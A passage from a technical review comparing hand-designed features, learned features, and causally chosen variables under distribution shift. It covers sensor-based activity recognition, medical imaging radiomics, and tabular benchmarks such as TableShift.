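Adding the hand-designed features to a network's inputs to make a hybrid helped mainly on new users. CNN-base gained 4.5 points on new users and 0.8 points with four sources, but lost half a point with one source. The hybrids had the best scores on the random split but stayed about three points behind logistic regression under shift. This fits the previous section's argument that extra inputs do not remove the solutions a network could already find.

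*Feature Anchors for Time-Series Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) introduces TCNet, a newer hybrid in which the formulas are more central. TCNet starts from computed features and learns corrections to them that depend on the context. The paper compares it with a random forest, a large set of decision trees, that receives essentially the same features, so the difference between the two measures what the learned part adds. The paper also criticises most earlier comparisons for giving the traditional side generic features or default settings. Bento and colleagues also took their features from a general library, so features written for the task might have done even better.

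### How firm is a five-point lead?

Scores on new users varied considerably between the five datasets, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points for CNN-base and 5.6 for logistic regression, while their averages differed by 6.3. Some of that variation arises because certain datasets are harder for every model, so the overlap between the two methods' scores does not cancel the lead. But five datasets can't settle which method is better, even if the same one wins on all of them, because if two methods were equally good, one or the other would still win all five about one time in sixteen.

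Other groups have found similar but weaker evidence. Bento and colleagues review two earlier studies, by Li and colleagues and by Logacjov and colleagues, that tested models on people who were not in the training data. In these studies, traditional methods mostly matched deep learning and sometimes beat it. In a third study, by Trabelsi and colleagues, only one of three deep networks outperformed a random forest with hand-designed features. Earlier studies that split their data at random had found that deep learning performed better.

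Hand-designed features don't prevent accuracy from falling on new people, either. In a study by Bragança and colleagues, accuracy with such features was 98% when training and test windows came from the same volunteers and 85.4% on volunteers left out of training. In a separate study, a deep network's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 85.1%. Both drops are large, though the two studies used different models and procedures.

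### Fewer parameters, or better inputs?

The lead of the designed features over the convolutional networks does not seem to come from small model size rather than the formulas themselves. Logistic regression with 192 inputs and five classes has only 965 parameters, and the convolutional networks have many more. The small network on designed features provides a partial check. It has 25,349 parameters, 26 times as many as logistic regression, yet its average under shift was less than half a point lower. Among the convolutional networks, the simplest did worst under shift.

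The comparison lacks the control described in the previous section, which gives the same classifiers the same number of features, chosen without subject knowledge. Each window contains 1,000 raw numbers (250 readings in each of four channels), so the control could use 192 random combinations of them. If those transferred as well as TSFEL's features, TSFEL's formulas would explain little of the transfer performance.

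Bento and colleagues attribute the advantage to domain knowledge, which people fix in advance and which should hold across tasks. This explanation is plausible but rather general. TSFEL is meant for any time series, and its formulas do not specifically guard against a change of phone or sensor position. Its features can also reflect the device's orientation, because the library computes them for each axis as well as for the magnitude.

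Many of these formulas discard exact timing. The average, the standard deviation and the dominant frequency of a window hardly change if a step falls a tenth of a second later. A convolutional network that passes its whole map of filter outputs to the final layers has to learn, at least in part, that such delays don't matter. Discarding exact timing may account for some of the benefit, though no experiment in the paper isolates this effect.

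Unstable training is another possible explanation. The convolutional networks' scores depended more on the learning rate and batch size, and their validation loss fluctuated much more during training than that of the simpler models. The researchers suspect that overparameterisation contributed. They also warn that when the validation loss fluctuates this much, it is a less reliable guide to performance on new data, so a network that appears good can fail where a simple model would not. Logistic regression is less prone to this instability because, with fixed inputs, its loss has no separate minima where different runs could end up.

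### Better training, and more varied data

A year later, the same group tried to close the gap by adding regularisation, or constraints that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely, to the networks' training. *Exploring Regularization Methods for Domain Generalization in Accelerometer-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Bento, Rebelo and colleagues, 2023) used the same datasets and settings as the earlier study.

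Mixup was one of the two methods that worked best. It trains on blends of two examples and of their labels:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A window that is 90% walking and 10% running gets a label in the same proportions, which makes the boundary between the classes smoother. The other, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights $\theta$ whose loss $L$ stays low even after the worst small change $\epsilon$:

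$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert \epsilon \rVert \le \rho}\ L(\theta + \epsilon).$$

| Model | New users | New dataset, four sources | New dataset, one source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.2 | 67.2 | 46.6 | 65.0 |
| ResNet with Mixup | 81.7 | 71.2 | 46.6 | 66.5 |
| ResNet with Mixup and SAM | 82.2 | 70.0 | 47.0 | 66.4 |
| ResNet plus designed features | 84.7 | 67.9 | 47.7 | 66.8 |
| Designed features, logistic regression | 87.1 | 71.9 | 51.0 | 70.0 |

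With four source datasets, Mixup brought the ResNet within a point of logistic regression and above the small network trained on designed features. It barely helped with new users and did not help when there was only one source dataset. On average, it closed about 30% of the gap. Mixup did not improve CNN-base, and combining Mixup with SAM did not improve the classifiers trained on designed features.

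Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features with the same relation to the label in every training domain, had mixed results. With each dataset as a domain, it raised the ResNet's score on a new dataset from 67.2 to 69.0, but it lowered the score on new users from 81.2 to 80.7 with each person as a domain, and it gave CNN-base no overall gain. Bento and colleagues left out the setting with a single source dataset because the method cannot run there in the usual way. They tried only three penalty strengths and tuned them on a small private dataset, which may have put the method at a disadvantage.

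The training data had a much larger effect than any of these differences. Training on four source datasets instead of one raised the ResNet's score by 20.7 points and logistic regression's by 21.0, about four times the average lead of hand-designed features. The choice between hand-designed features and neural networks matters less here than whether the training recordings resemble those the model will be used on.

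Sensor position probably accounts for much of this. One of the five datasets has recordings from a trouser pocket, the arm, the wrist and the belt, and another has them from the hip, the chest and the ankles. A model trained only on the first gets no data from the chest or ankles. Four datasets together cover many more positions, as well as more people and devices.

Napoli and Borin (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, measured how much a phone's position on the body affects its sensor data. They trained a logistic regression to tell which of two sources a window came from, using only its frequencies, and scored the result from 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right). The score averaged 0.91 for sources with the same people, phones and protocol but different body positions, and was 0.78 for different datasets with roughly the same position.

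A fixed formula computes these frequencies, and they indicate the source of a recording quite well. Computing features by formula therefore does not by itself hide the domain from a classifier. Designers have to choose formulas that exclude information about the domain, which is hard for sensor position because an ankle moves differently from a waist.

### Newer networks and training methods

Two large benchmarks have since tested many more ways of training networks for this task. Neither includes a classifier on hand-designed features, so they can show how much networks have improved but not whether they now match such classifiers.

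In *HAROOD*, Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026) compared sixteen training methods on six sensor datasets, with shifts to new people, sensor positions and datasets, and to later times. They trained 88,320 networks, half of them convolutional and half transformers. No method was best everywhere, and ordinary training had the highest accuracy when the sensor position changed. ERM++, an improved version of ordinary training, ranked first with the convolutional network and fourteenth with the transformer.

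Methods made for activity recognition did not stand out. Two of them, LAG and DDLearn, ranked twelfth and fifteenth with the convolutional network and fell well short of the results in their original papers. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they made to run all methods under equal conditions may have caused this shortfall.

They also varied network size on one dataset of muscles' electrical activity during hand gestures. With ordinary training, accuracy rose from 66.2% for a small network to 70.2% for a medium one and 71.7% for a large one. This is further evidence against the idea that designed features do better merely because their classifiers are small. However, muscle signals are not accelerometer readings, and another training method, Fish, did slightly worse with larger networks.

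Napoli and Borin's September 2026 study is larger still, with 410,400 training runs. It combines four networks with thirteen training objectives, five ways of setting the starting weights and three optional changes to the network's design. Six of its tests hold out one smartphone dataset or recording position at a time, and four hold out a body position while keeping everything else the same.

| Training | Accuracy on a new dataset | Accuracy at a new position |
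|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, mean of four networks | 67.7% | 47.5% |
| Best combination, mean of four networks | 70.5% | 52.5% |

Replacing only the training objective gave no statistically significant improvement in either column. The best combinations both paired ERM++ with a network that adjusts its filters to each input. Their gains of about 3 and 5 points are similar in size to the lead that hand-designed features had in 2022, but the results aren't directly comparable because the activities, datasets and measure of success all differ.

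Part of the problem is deciding when to stop training. Many networks performed better on the new domain at some other point in training than at the one chosen using validation data from the training domains. For the best combinations of all three kinds of change, this usual method of selection captured only 53% of the possible improvement on new datasets and 26% at new positions. The researchers had to use labels from the test domain to find the better versions. The convolutional networks of 2022 may have fallen short of their potential for the same reason, and better selection could narrow the gap without new features.

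These modern networks still rely on some hand design. Before training, Napoli and Borin convert all recordings to the same sampling rate and units and remove gravity from the acceleration. Someone decided in advance that these differences should not influence the answer, and people design features by the same reasoning. Removing gravity has a drawback, because it also removes the cue to posture discussed in the previous section.

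### Sensor foundation models

The networks in these comparisons learned from a few labelled datasets. A foundation model first trains on a large body of recordings, usually without labels, and developers then adapt it to particular tasks. *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines these models partly by their ability to generalise across users, devices and datasets. If pretraining produces that ability, it could give networks the advantage that designed features had in 2022.

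Results so far are uneven. In *Foundation models for movement data*, Bräuer, Cauchi and Strodthoff (2026) compared four open foundation models for accelerometer data with ordinary supervised models on 19 tasks. Neither kind of model was consistently better at activity recognition. But some foundation models were best at detecting falls and stress, and they were the most robust to changes in sensor position. Position was the strongest source of shift in Napoli and Borin's measurements, so this result is promising for learned features.

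Direct comparisons with designed features exist, but they test a milder shift. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* (2026) compares a new foundation model called Sensori, and several others, with 22 designed features. These include the mean, standard deviation and range of each axis, the correlations between axes, and statistics of the magnitude, all computed over a minute of movement. The test participants are not used in training, but they come from the same dataset as the training participants. The comparison therefore corresponds to the "new users" setting of 2022, not to a new dataset.

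The clearest result in favour of pretraining comes from a related kind of sensor, used in wristbands to record skin conductance as a sign of sweating and stress. In *A Foundation Model for Electrodermal Activity Data* (2026), a linear classifier on the pretrained model's features beat one on generic hand-designed features in 14 of 15 experiments. Some of these experiments used recordings from brands of device other than the one used in pretraining. The result shows that the learned features remain useful on other devices, but the final classifier was trained on labelled data for each task. Moving a finished classifier to a new device without labels is a harder problem.

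There appears to be no published comparison of hand-designed features and a motion-sensor foundation model in which both are trained on some labelled datasets and then tested unchanged on a new one. One obstacle is that few suitable models are available. According to *MorphCL* (2026), most are closed because of privacy or work on windows of several minutes, and only one public model suits the short windows needed to recognise activities as they happen. A fair test would add such a model to the four settings of Bento and colleagues and use the same simple classifier with both sets of features.

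Language models may reduce the human effort needed to design features. *DeepFeature* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses one to propose formulas for signals such as heart rhythm and skin conductance, write the code for them and revise the set based on a classifier's performance. When tested on people absent from the training data, this method had the highest average score across eight health tasks, 4.6% above the best alternative. In a preliminary experiment on detecting stress, however, expert-validated features scored 10.6% higher than those the language model proposed from a general description of the task. Both sets consisted of formulas, so the difference came from which formulas were chosen.

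## Do hand-designed features transfer better in medical imaging?

On medical scans, hand-designed features have mostly not transferred to new hospitals better than deep networks. In published comparisons, deep networks did slightly better, the reverse of the result on motion sensors. Some of that difference may come from how researchers run and publish such comparisons.

### From an outlined tumour to a prediction

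Researchers call the hand-designed approach radiomics. Someone outlines a region of a scan, such as a tumour, usually with the help of software. A program then computes a fixed list of numbers from the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) inside the outline. A simple classifier, such as logistic regression or a set of decision trees, turns these numbers into a prediction. PyRadiomics, a widely used open-source library, computes about a hundred basic features. Some describe the region's shape, such as its volume, and others its intensity, such as the average brightness. Most describe texture, meaning how the brightness of neighbouring voxels is related.

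To measure texture, the program sorts the brightness values into numbered bins and counts how often each pair of bins occurs side by side. If $P(i,j)$ is the share of neighbouring pairs with bin numbers $i$ and $j$, one texture feature is the contrast:

$$\text{contrast} = \sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, P(i,j).$$

The rows 1, 1, 2, 2 and 1, 2, 1, 2 have the same average and the same spread, but their contrasts are 1/3 and 1.

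A scanner's settings can change the contrast value while the tumour stays the same. Suppose one bin covers brightness values from 25 to 50 and the next from 50 to 75. Neighbouring voxels of 47 and 49 share a bin, but if the whole image becomes 2 units brighter, they fall into different bins and the contrast rises. A setting that smooths the image usually lowers the contrast because it makes neighbouring voxels more alike.

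### Tests at another hospital

External validation means testing a finished model on patients from a hospital that supplied no training data. Internal validation uses different patients from the same hospital. Most studies report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a random patient with the condition ($x^+$) gets a higher score than a random patient without it ($x^-$):

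$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(f(x^+) > f(x^-)\big),$$

with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

A 2023 systematic review covered 69 studies that trained both kinds of model on the same three-dimensional scans. Nearly nine in ten of the studies were about tumours.

| Test patients | Comparisons | Deep model better | Designed features better | No difference | Median AUC advantage of deep models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
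| Same hospital | 66 | 49 | 13 | 4 | 0.045 |
| Another hospital | 20 | 13 | 4 | 3 | 0.025 |

Models that combined designed and learned features did better than either kind alone in 5 of 8 external tests and worse in 2, with a median gain of 0.025.

An AUC advantage of 0.025 means that the deep model correctly ranks 25 more out of every 1,000 pairs of patients. The external test groups had a median size of 94 patients. With that many patients, split evenly between the two classes, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05. Testing both models on the same patients cancels part of this noise, but a single study can rarely show which model is better. The studies are more informative together, because if neither kind of model were better, they would split at least as unevenly as 13 to 4 only about one time in 20.

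Most of the 69 studies had no external test, so the two rows of the table describe different sets of studies. The smaller advantage at other hospitals therefore may not mean that designed features lose less accuracy when the hospital changes.

The review also warns of several biases. Many researchers set out to show that deep learning is better, so they may tune the network carefully but give the designed features a single, untested selection method. If the network does badly, they may suspect a mistake in training and never publish. Both habits favour deep models. Data leakage, where information about the test patients reaches the model during development, can favour either approach. Some teams seem to have selected their designed features using data from all the patients before setting some aside for testing, and others may have used the test patients' data while training the network.

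Some published studies report negative results for deep learning. *Deep learning-based radiomics does not improve residual cancer burden prediction post-chemotherapy* compares learned features from breast scans with two standard predictors, tumour volume and subtype. The researchers trained on 105 patients from one institution and tested on 41 from three others. The learned features did not improve on volume and subtype, even though volume is about as simple as a designed feature can be.

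### Formulas that respond to the scanner

Hand-designed features have no clear lead partly because they can change between scans of the same object. Jimenez-del-Toro, Aberle and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Stability and Discriminatory Power of Hand-crafted Versus Deep Radiomics*, measured this with a phantom, a 3D-printed copy of a patient's abdomen. Its liver contains normal tissue and three kinds of lesion. They scanned it on one machine with eight combinations of reconstruction settings, such as slice thickness and the algorithm that builds the image, and repeated each combination 30 times.

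They compared 86 designed features with 30 learned ones. The learned features came from a small network they had trained to distinguish five organs in other patients' scans. For each feature and tissue, they tested whether the values differed significantly between each pair of setting combinations, for a total of 112 tests per feature. They counted a feature as stable in a test if its values did not differ significantly.

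| Features | Stable across settings | Able to distinguish two tissues |
|---|---|---|
| Designed (PyRadiomics) | 3.0% of tests | 86.9% of tests |
| Designed (wavelet filters) | 1.7% | 95.8% |
| Learned | 9.6% | 93.5% |

The learned features were about three times as stable as the PyRadiomics ones, but both kinds changed in more than 90% of the tests. Those percentages may overstate the problem in practice, because a phantom doesn't breathe or move, so 30 repeated scans can reveal differences too small to affect a diagnosis. The study also varied only the settings of one scanner, and scanners from different manufacturers might affect the two kinds of features differently.

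Khan, Bernatz and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios*, measured the effect on predictions. Their phantom consisted of four kiwis, four limes, four apples and four onions. They scanned it with five MRI sequences (different ways of making an image on the same kind of machine) and trained classifiers to identify each item. Earlier work had identified 8 of the 107 standard features as stable across all five sequences. Most of the 8 describe shape or overall intensity. The table gives F1 scores for classifiers using only these 8 features and for classifiers using all 107.

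| Training scans | Test scans | 8 stable features | All 107 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence (T2 mapping) | Other sequences | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| All five sequences | Phantom turned by 90 degrees | 0.81 | About 0.80 |
| All five sequences | Only the middle half of each fruit outlined | 0.68 | 0.53 |

Trained on one sequence with all 107 features, the classifier did little better than guessing among four fruits. People had fixed the formula for every feature in advance, so hand design alone gave no protection. The improvement came from dropping the features that respond to the sequence. When the training data covered all five sequences, dropping those features made almost no difference on the turned phantom, though it still helped with incomplete outlines.

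Selecting stable features wasn't always enough. Classifiers trained only on T2-HASTE, a fast sequence with few stable features, scored between 0.30 and 0.41 even with the selected eight. The study's design also partly explains the good results. The eight features had been stable on the same five sequences that Khan and colleagues used for testing, so they might not be stable on a sixth. All the scans also show the same 16 fruits, so a classifier could recognise a particular apple by its size, which it couldn't do with tumours in new patients.

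Radiomics does not avoid underspecification either. According to *Reproducibility and interpretability in radiomics* (2025), studies often have more features than patients, and many of the features are highly correlated. With 105 features and 100 patients, even a linear classifier is usually overparameterised.

### Can more data replace the formulas?

*Should end-to-end deep learning replace handcrafted radiomics?* (Buvat, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) is a journal article written jointly by supporters of both approaches. End-to-end learning trains a whole network to go from the raw scan to the answer. Four of its seven authors had argued the question publicly at a nuclear medicine meeting in June 2023 (covered by Morton, 2023, in *SNMMI*).

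Joyita Dutta and Abhinav Jha argued for deep learning. Dutta said that networks reach very high accuracy and find the relevant part of the image themselves, so doctors don't have to outline it. Jha's argument bears directly on distribution shift. He said that a network can learn to account for variation in scanners and protocols if it has enough data.

Irène Buvat and Eliot Siegel defended radiomics. Buvat pointed to a 2022 competition to predict how long patients with head and neck cancer would survive without a recurrence. The training set had 488 patients, and the three best entries all used hand-designed features. Siegel objected to the cost of training data. A lung screening trial with 53,454 patients, which he described as a source of such data for AI, cost a quarter of a billion dollars. He added that tumours show little texture in the low-resolution images of nuclear medicine, which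 leaves less for a network to discover. He expected the two approaches to complement each other.

The disagreement depends on how much varied data a developer can get. Most studies in the 2023 review did not meet Jha's condition, since more than half used data from a single site and their training groups typically had fewer than 200 patients. A network cannot learn how scanners differ if it is trained on images from only one. Yet the networks slightly outperformed hand-designed features at other hospitals, so Siegel's claim that networks need very large datasets also looks too strong.

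Pretraining may explain why networks worked with so few patients. In the review's external tests, deep models had a median advantage of 0.09 when pretrained on other images, and only 0.01 otherwise. These figures are rough because they split just 20 comparisons between the two groups. A study of chest X-rays described in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *New Paper Comparing Radiomics, Deep Learning, and Dataset Size* (2025) gives some support to Siegel's view. Deep models reached the highest accuracy with larger datasets, while radiomics depended less on the amount of data. However, that study examined dataset size, not a change of hospital.

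### Pretrained networks on lung scans

In *Foundation Models vs. Radiomics for Lung Computed Tomography*, Neukirch, Maurer and Strodthoff (2026) compared pretrained networks with hand-designed features under the same conditions. They trained several standard classifiers on each set of features, using 338 lung cancer patients from one public collection, and tested them on 84 others from the same collection and up to 211 from a second one. The learned features came from three frozen foundation models. Curia and Curia-2 were pretrained on medical scans (150,000 examinations in Curia's case), and DINOv3 on ordinary images. The hand-designed features were 105 PyRadiomics measures, computed slice by slice or on the whole tumour.

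Moving to the second collection lowered the AUC by 0.05 to 0.08 on average, depending on the task. Neukirch and colleagues rated each combination by the lower of its two AUCs, one for each collection. Neither kind of feature was better throughout:

- For **tumour stage**, designed features had the highest median and the best single result, 0.722. Stage depends largely on size, which shape features measure directly.
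- For **two-year survival**, designed features had the highest median, but some combinations with learned features scored higher than any with designed ones.
- For **tumour type** (squamous or not), learned features were ahead, with a best result of 0.632 for Curia.

A fourth task, separating large from small tumours, says little, because the labels came from the same outlines that the designed features use.

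Comparing the features by their median result and by their best result are both slightly unfair. Designed features always came from the tumour outline, while many of the combinations with learned features used the whole scan or an outline of the lungs, which lowered their median on some tasks. The researchers also tried many more combinations with learned features, which tends to raise the best result by luck.

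The choice of a single all-purpose method is just as close. Neukirch and colleagues recommend Curia with the tumour outline because it had the best average rank across the three tasks. A combination with hand-designed features ranked eighth but had a slightly higher average AUC.

| Features and classifier | Stage | Survival | Type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curia, tumour outline, CatBoost | 0.668 | 0.543 | 0.582 | 0.598 |
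| Radiomics on the whole tumour, TabPFN | 0.686 | 0.587 | 0.538 | 0.604 |
| Curia-2, lung outline, logistic regression | 0.535 | 0.616 | 0.576 | 0.576 |

None of these models would be much use to a doctor, and several score close to chance. Only 63 patients in the second collection had survival labels, so an AUC near 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than most of the differences in the survival column. The two collections differ in their patients as well as their hospitals. The second has far more early-stage tumours (82% compared with 59%), so not all of the loss comes from the scanners.

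For tumour stage, changing the outline that set which part of the scan the model could use shifted the AUC by 0.18 on average, compared with 0.09 for changing the features. Human knowledge helped here by limiting the model to the relevant part of the scan, which could benefit learned features as much as designed ones. For tumour type, however, the lung outline did slightly better than the tumour outline. Squamous tumours tend to grow near the centre of the lungs, and cutting away everything around the tumour removes the information about its location.

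### Shortcuts in multimodal models

Learned features can still rely on shortcuts after broad pretraining. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images and text as input and answer in text, in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*. The models' main task was to judge whether a photographed skin lesion was malignant.

To find out which visual properties affected the answer, they started from a list of about 20,000 common words and some medical terms. A second model, trained to match pictures with text, scored how well each word fitted each photograph. For every word, the researchers then found the direction $v$ in the first model's internal activations $a$ that best predicted those scores, and measured how much a small step in that direction would change the log-probability $S$ of the answer "malignant":

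$$\psi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_{a} S(a_i)\cdot v,$$

where $N$ is the number of photographs. On artificial pictures in which a spurious correlation had reversed since training, this measure gave the correct direction of the feature's effect 92% of the time. A method that looked only at correlations between pictures and answers did so 18% of the time. The measure failed for properties that concern position, such as left and right.

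In the skin photographs, "tattoo" was among the words that raised the predicted probability of malignancy. The photographs that best matched the word showed blue or purple ink markings, the same cue that misled the skin-cancer network of Winkler and colleagues, described earlier. When Janizek and colleagues then drew such markings on computer-generated pictures of skin, the predicted probability of malignancy rose.

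The shortcut also depended on the prompt. On darker skin, the ink had an effect whether or not the prompt included example photographs with answers, but on lighter skin it had an effect only without them. A hospital could therefore change which patients a shortcut affects by rewriting the prompt, without retraining the model.

A model also gave lower probabilities of malignancy for pictures of the face, neck or scalp than for plain skin, which could lead to missed cancers there. In a smaller experiment on chest X-rays, the presence of wires, such as those of pacemakers and heart monitors, was among the properties that most affected the judgement of whether an image was abnormal. Wires show that doctors were already treating or monitoring the patient, but they don't show what is wrong with the lungs.

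The method needs access to a model's internal activations, so the experiments used versions of OpenFlamingo with three and four billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The experiments show that the shortcuts exist in these models, but not how common they are in larger ones or how much they would reduce accuracy at a new hospital. Measurements taken only inside an outline of the lesion would exclude the scalp and the wires, but not necessarily ink that reaches the edge of a mole.

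## Does choosing causal variables by hand help on tabular data?

Choosing causal variables by hand has made models less accurate in new domains on the tabular benchmarks tested so far. It could still help elsewhere, because those benchmarks may contain little of the kind of shift it guards against.

Causal variables are the columns of a table that influence the target. A common recommendation is to keep these and drop the columns that are only correlated with the target.

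### The argument for causal variables

Suppose a model predicts whether a person has diabetes. Past smoking raises the risk of diabetes. Having health insurance is partly a consequence of diabetes, because people with the disease have a reason to get cover for their high treatment costs. If the model is then used in a country where everybody is insured, insurance status can't help it predict diabetes, but past smoking should still affect the body in the same way. A model that relies on smoking should therefore lose less accuracy there than one that relies on insurance.

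In symbols, let the target be

$$y = f(x_{\text{causes}}, \varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for chance and is independent of the causes. If $f$ and the distribution of $\varepsilon$ stay the same in every domain, then

$$P^{\text{train}}(y \mid x_{\text{causes}}) = P^{\text{test}}(y \mid x_{\text{causes}}),$$

whatever happens to the other variables. A predictor that uses all the causes correctly then has the lowest worst-case error:

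$$\theta_{\text{causal}} = \arg\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(y, f_\theta(x))\big].$$

Here $Q$ ranges over every distribution that could arise if someone set the variables other than $y$ to arbitrary values.

This guarantee holds only if the table includes all the causes and the mechanism $f$ does not change. It also covers only the worst case. Under a mild shift, a model that uses all the variables can do better than one that uses only the causes, as in the linear example in an earlier section.

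### Sixteen tasks, three sets of variables

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea on 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark that Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*.

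For each task, Nastl and Hardt consulted published research and sorted the variables into nested sets. They called a variable causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. The larger "arguably causal" set adds variables whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or runs both ways. The largest set contains every variable. In five tasks they also identified anti-causal variables, which the target almost certainly influences.

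For diabetes, the causal variables are education, past smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can increase weight. High blood pressure and current insurance are anti-causal. The table compares this task with one about income, where the causal variables are age, sex, race and place of birth.

| | Diabetes | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Has a diabetes diagnosis | Earns at least $56,000 |
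| What separates the domains | Race | Region (New England is the new domain) |
| All variables | 25 | 23 |
| Arguably causal variables | 17 | 15 |
| Causal variables | 4 | 4 |
| Accuracy lost in the new domain by a tuned tree model with all variables | 4.48 points | 1.25 points |

The researchers trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison. These included neural networks for tabular data and gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They also included methods designed for distribution shift, such as group DRO and IRM. The researchers tuned every method using only data from the training domains.

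In all 16 tasks, models with all the variables had the highest accuracy in both the familiar and the new domains, within the margin of error. Models with the arguably causal variables likewise did better than models with the causal variables. The loss of accuracy between domains was significantly smaller with all the variables than with the causal set in seven tasks. It was significantly larger only for hospital mortality, where the causal models predicted the more common answer for nearly everybody.

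*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) used the same sorting on some TableShift tasks. The table gives the average accuracies in percent.

| Model | Familiar domains: causal | Arguably causal | All | New domains: causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 81.2 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Plain neural network | 80.5 | 81.9 | 83.6 | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
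| Group DRO | 80.9 | 83.8 | 78.4 | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 67.9 | 68.2 | 71.2 | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

With XGBoost, using the strict causal set instead of all the variables lowered accuracy in new domains by 7 points, while using the arguably causal set lowered it by only 0.3. For the plain network and group DRO, the arguably causal set did slightly better than all the variables. These are averages over five random choices of training settings, so the small differences may be noise. Most of the loss in accuracy came from excluding variables whose role was uncertain. Excluding those that weren't even arguably causal made little difference to the three more accurate methods.

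### How well the result holds up

Sorting variables by hand will misplace some, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to see whether this mattered. They removed each causal variable in turn, separately added each remaining variable to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random sets of variables for each task. In 15 of the 16 tasks, no model trained on a reduced or random set did significantly better in the new domain than models trained on all the variables.

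How informative the random sets are depends on the task. Predicting high lead levels in children's blood uses 7 variables, which form only 127 non-empty sets, so 500 draws could cover nearly all of them. The income task has 23 variables and more than 8 million possible sets.

The exception was ASSISTments, where a model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly and the new domain is other schools. Every random set that did better than the full set lacked the variable for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That variable is one of the clearest causes in the study, since the skill a question requires surely affects whether a student gets it right. Yet dropping it improved transfer, and the researchers could not explain why.

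Models that used only the anti-causal variables did no better than a constant answer in familiar domains, and in two of the five tasks they did extremely badly in new ones. Yet adding these variables to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks. A variable that is nearly useless or even harmful alone can therefore still help a model interpret the others.

Algorithms for discovering causes from data did not improve on human judgement. One of them, the PC algorithm, found causes in only 4 of 14 tasks. In the unemployment task, it selected the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of unemployment than a cause.

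The comparison has two weaknesses. In 7 of the 16 tasks, models with the causal variables mostly predicted the more common outcome for everyone. They had learned hardly any relation between the variables and the target, so those tasks can show that the causal set is uninformative but not whether causal relations transfer. The causal sets are also very small. Two tasks about intensive care have 7,491 variables, of which only 5 count as causal. Nastl and Hardt compared their random sets with the full set, not with causal sets of the same size, so the comparison doesn't show whether a small set of causal variables transfers better than an equally small set of other variables.

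### Did the causal variables have stable relations?

Machlanski and colleagues replied that the benchmark did not meet the conditions of the theory. They examined the three tasks where the causal set fell furthest behind: income, voting and public health insurance. Nastl and Hardt's plots showed how much each variable's relation to the target changed between domains. Many of the largest changes were for variables labelled causal or arguably causal, including race and place of birth in the income task. For many of the non-causal variables, the relation hardly changed.

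A model with all the variables could therefore use many stable non-causal relations, while the causal model had to rely on several unstable relations. If the change had affected the non-causal variables instead, the causal model could have outperformed it, as it does in the linear example when the relation reverses.

Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either Nastl and Hardt mislabelled some variables or unmeasured causes interfered. A third possibility is that a single variable's relation to the target changed, which can happen even if the mechanism stays fixed and every variable is labelled correctly. Suppose $y = x_1 + x_2$ in every domain. If $x_2$ rises by 0.5 on average for each unit of $x_1$, then $y$ rises by 1.5 on average. If $x_2$ falls by 0.5 instead in another domain, $y$ rises by only 0.5. The plots would show a large change for $x_1$, yet a model that uses both causes would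 predict $y$ correctly in both domains.

For the public insurance task, it also matters that the benchmark divides people into domains by disability status. Two of the causal variables with large changes record difficulty seeing and cognitive difficulty. People without a disability have neither, so these variables have the same value for everyone in their domain.

The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt write that their findings contradict the belief that typical tables satisfy the theory's assumptions, not the theory itself. The reply does not refute their practical advice to train the best possible model on all the variables in such tables. However, they have not shown that causal selection fails when non-causal relations change sharply, because the three tasks in the reply contain little such change.

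Machlanski and colleagues also criticise the study for not checking whether each variable's relation with the target was stable before including it. But a developer can check stability only between domains in the data, and the check would keep any stable variable, causal or not, so it would be a different method from choosing causes by judgement.

Nastl and Hardt leave it to supporters of causal methods to find real datasets where these methods succeed. They suggest two tasks to try, predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the hospital's information system. In both cases, developers know in advance that something other than the patients' health will change, such as their treatment or how staff record patient data.

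### What lowers accuracy in TableShift

Results across the TableShift benchmark help explain why selecting variables helped so little. Gardner and colleagues included a task only if well-tuned tree models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy in the new domain. Across the 15 tasks, the loss ranges from 1.25 points for income to 34.49 points for ASSISTments.

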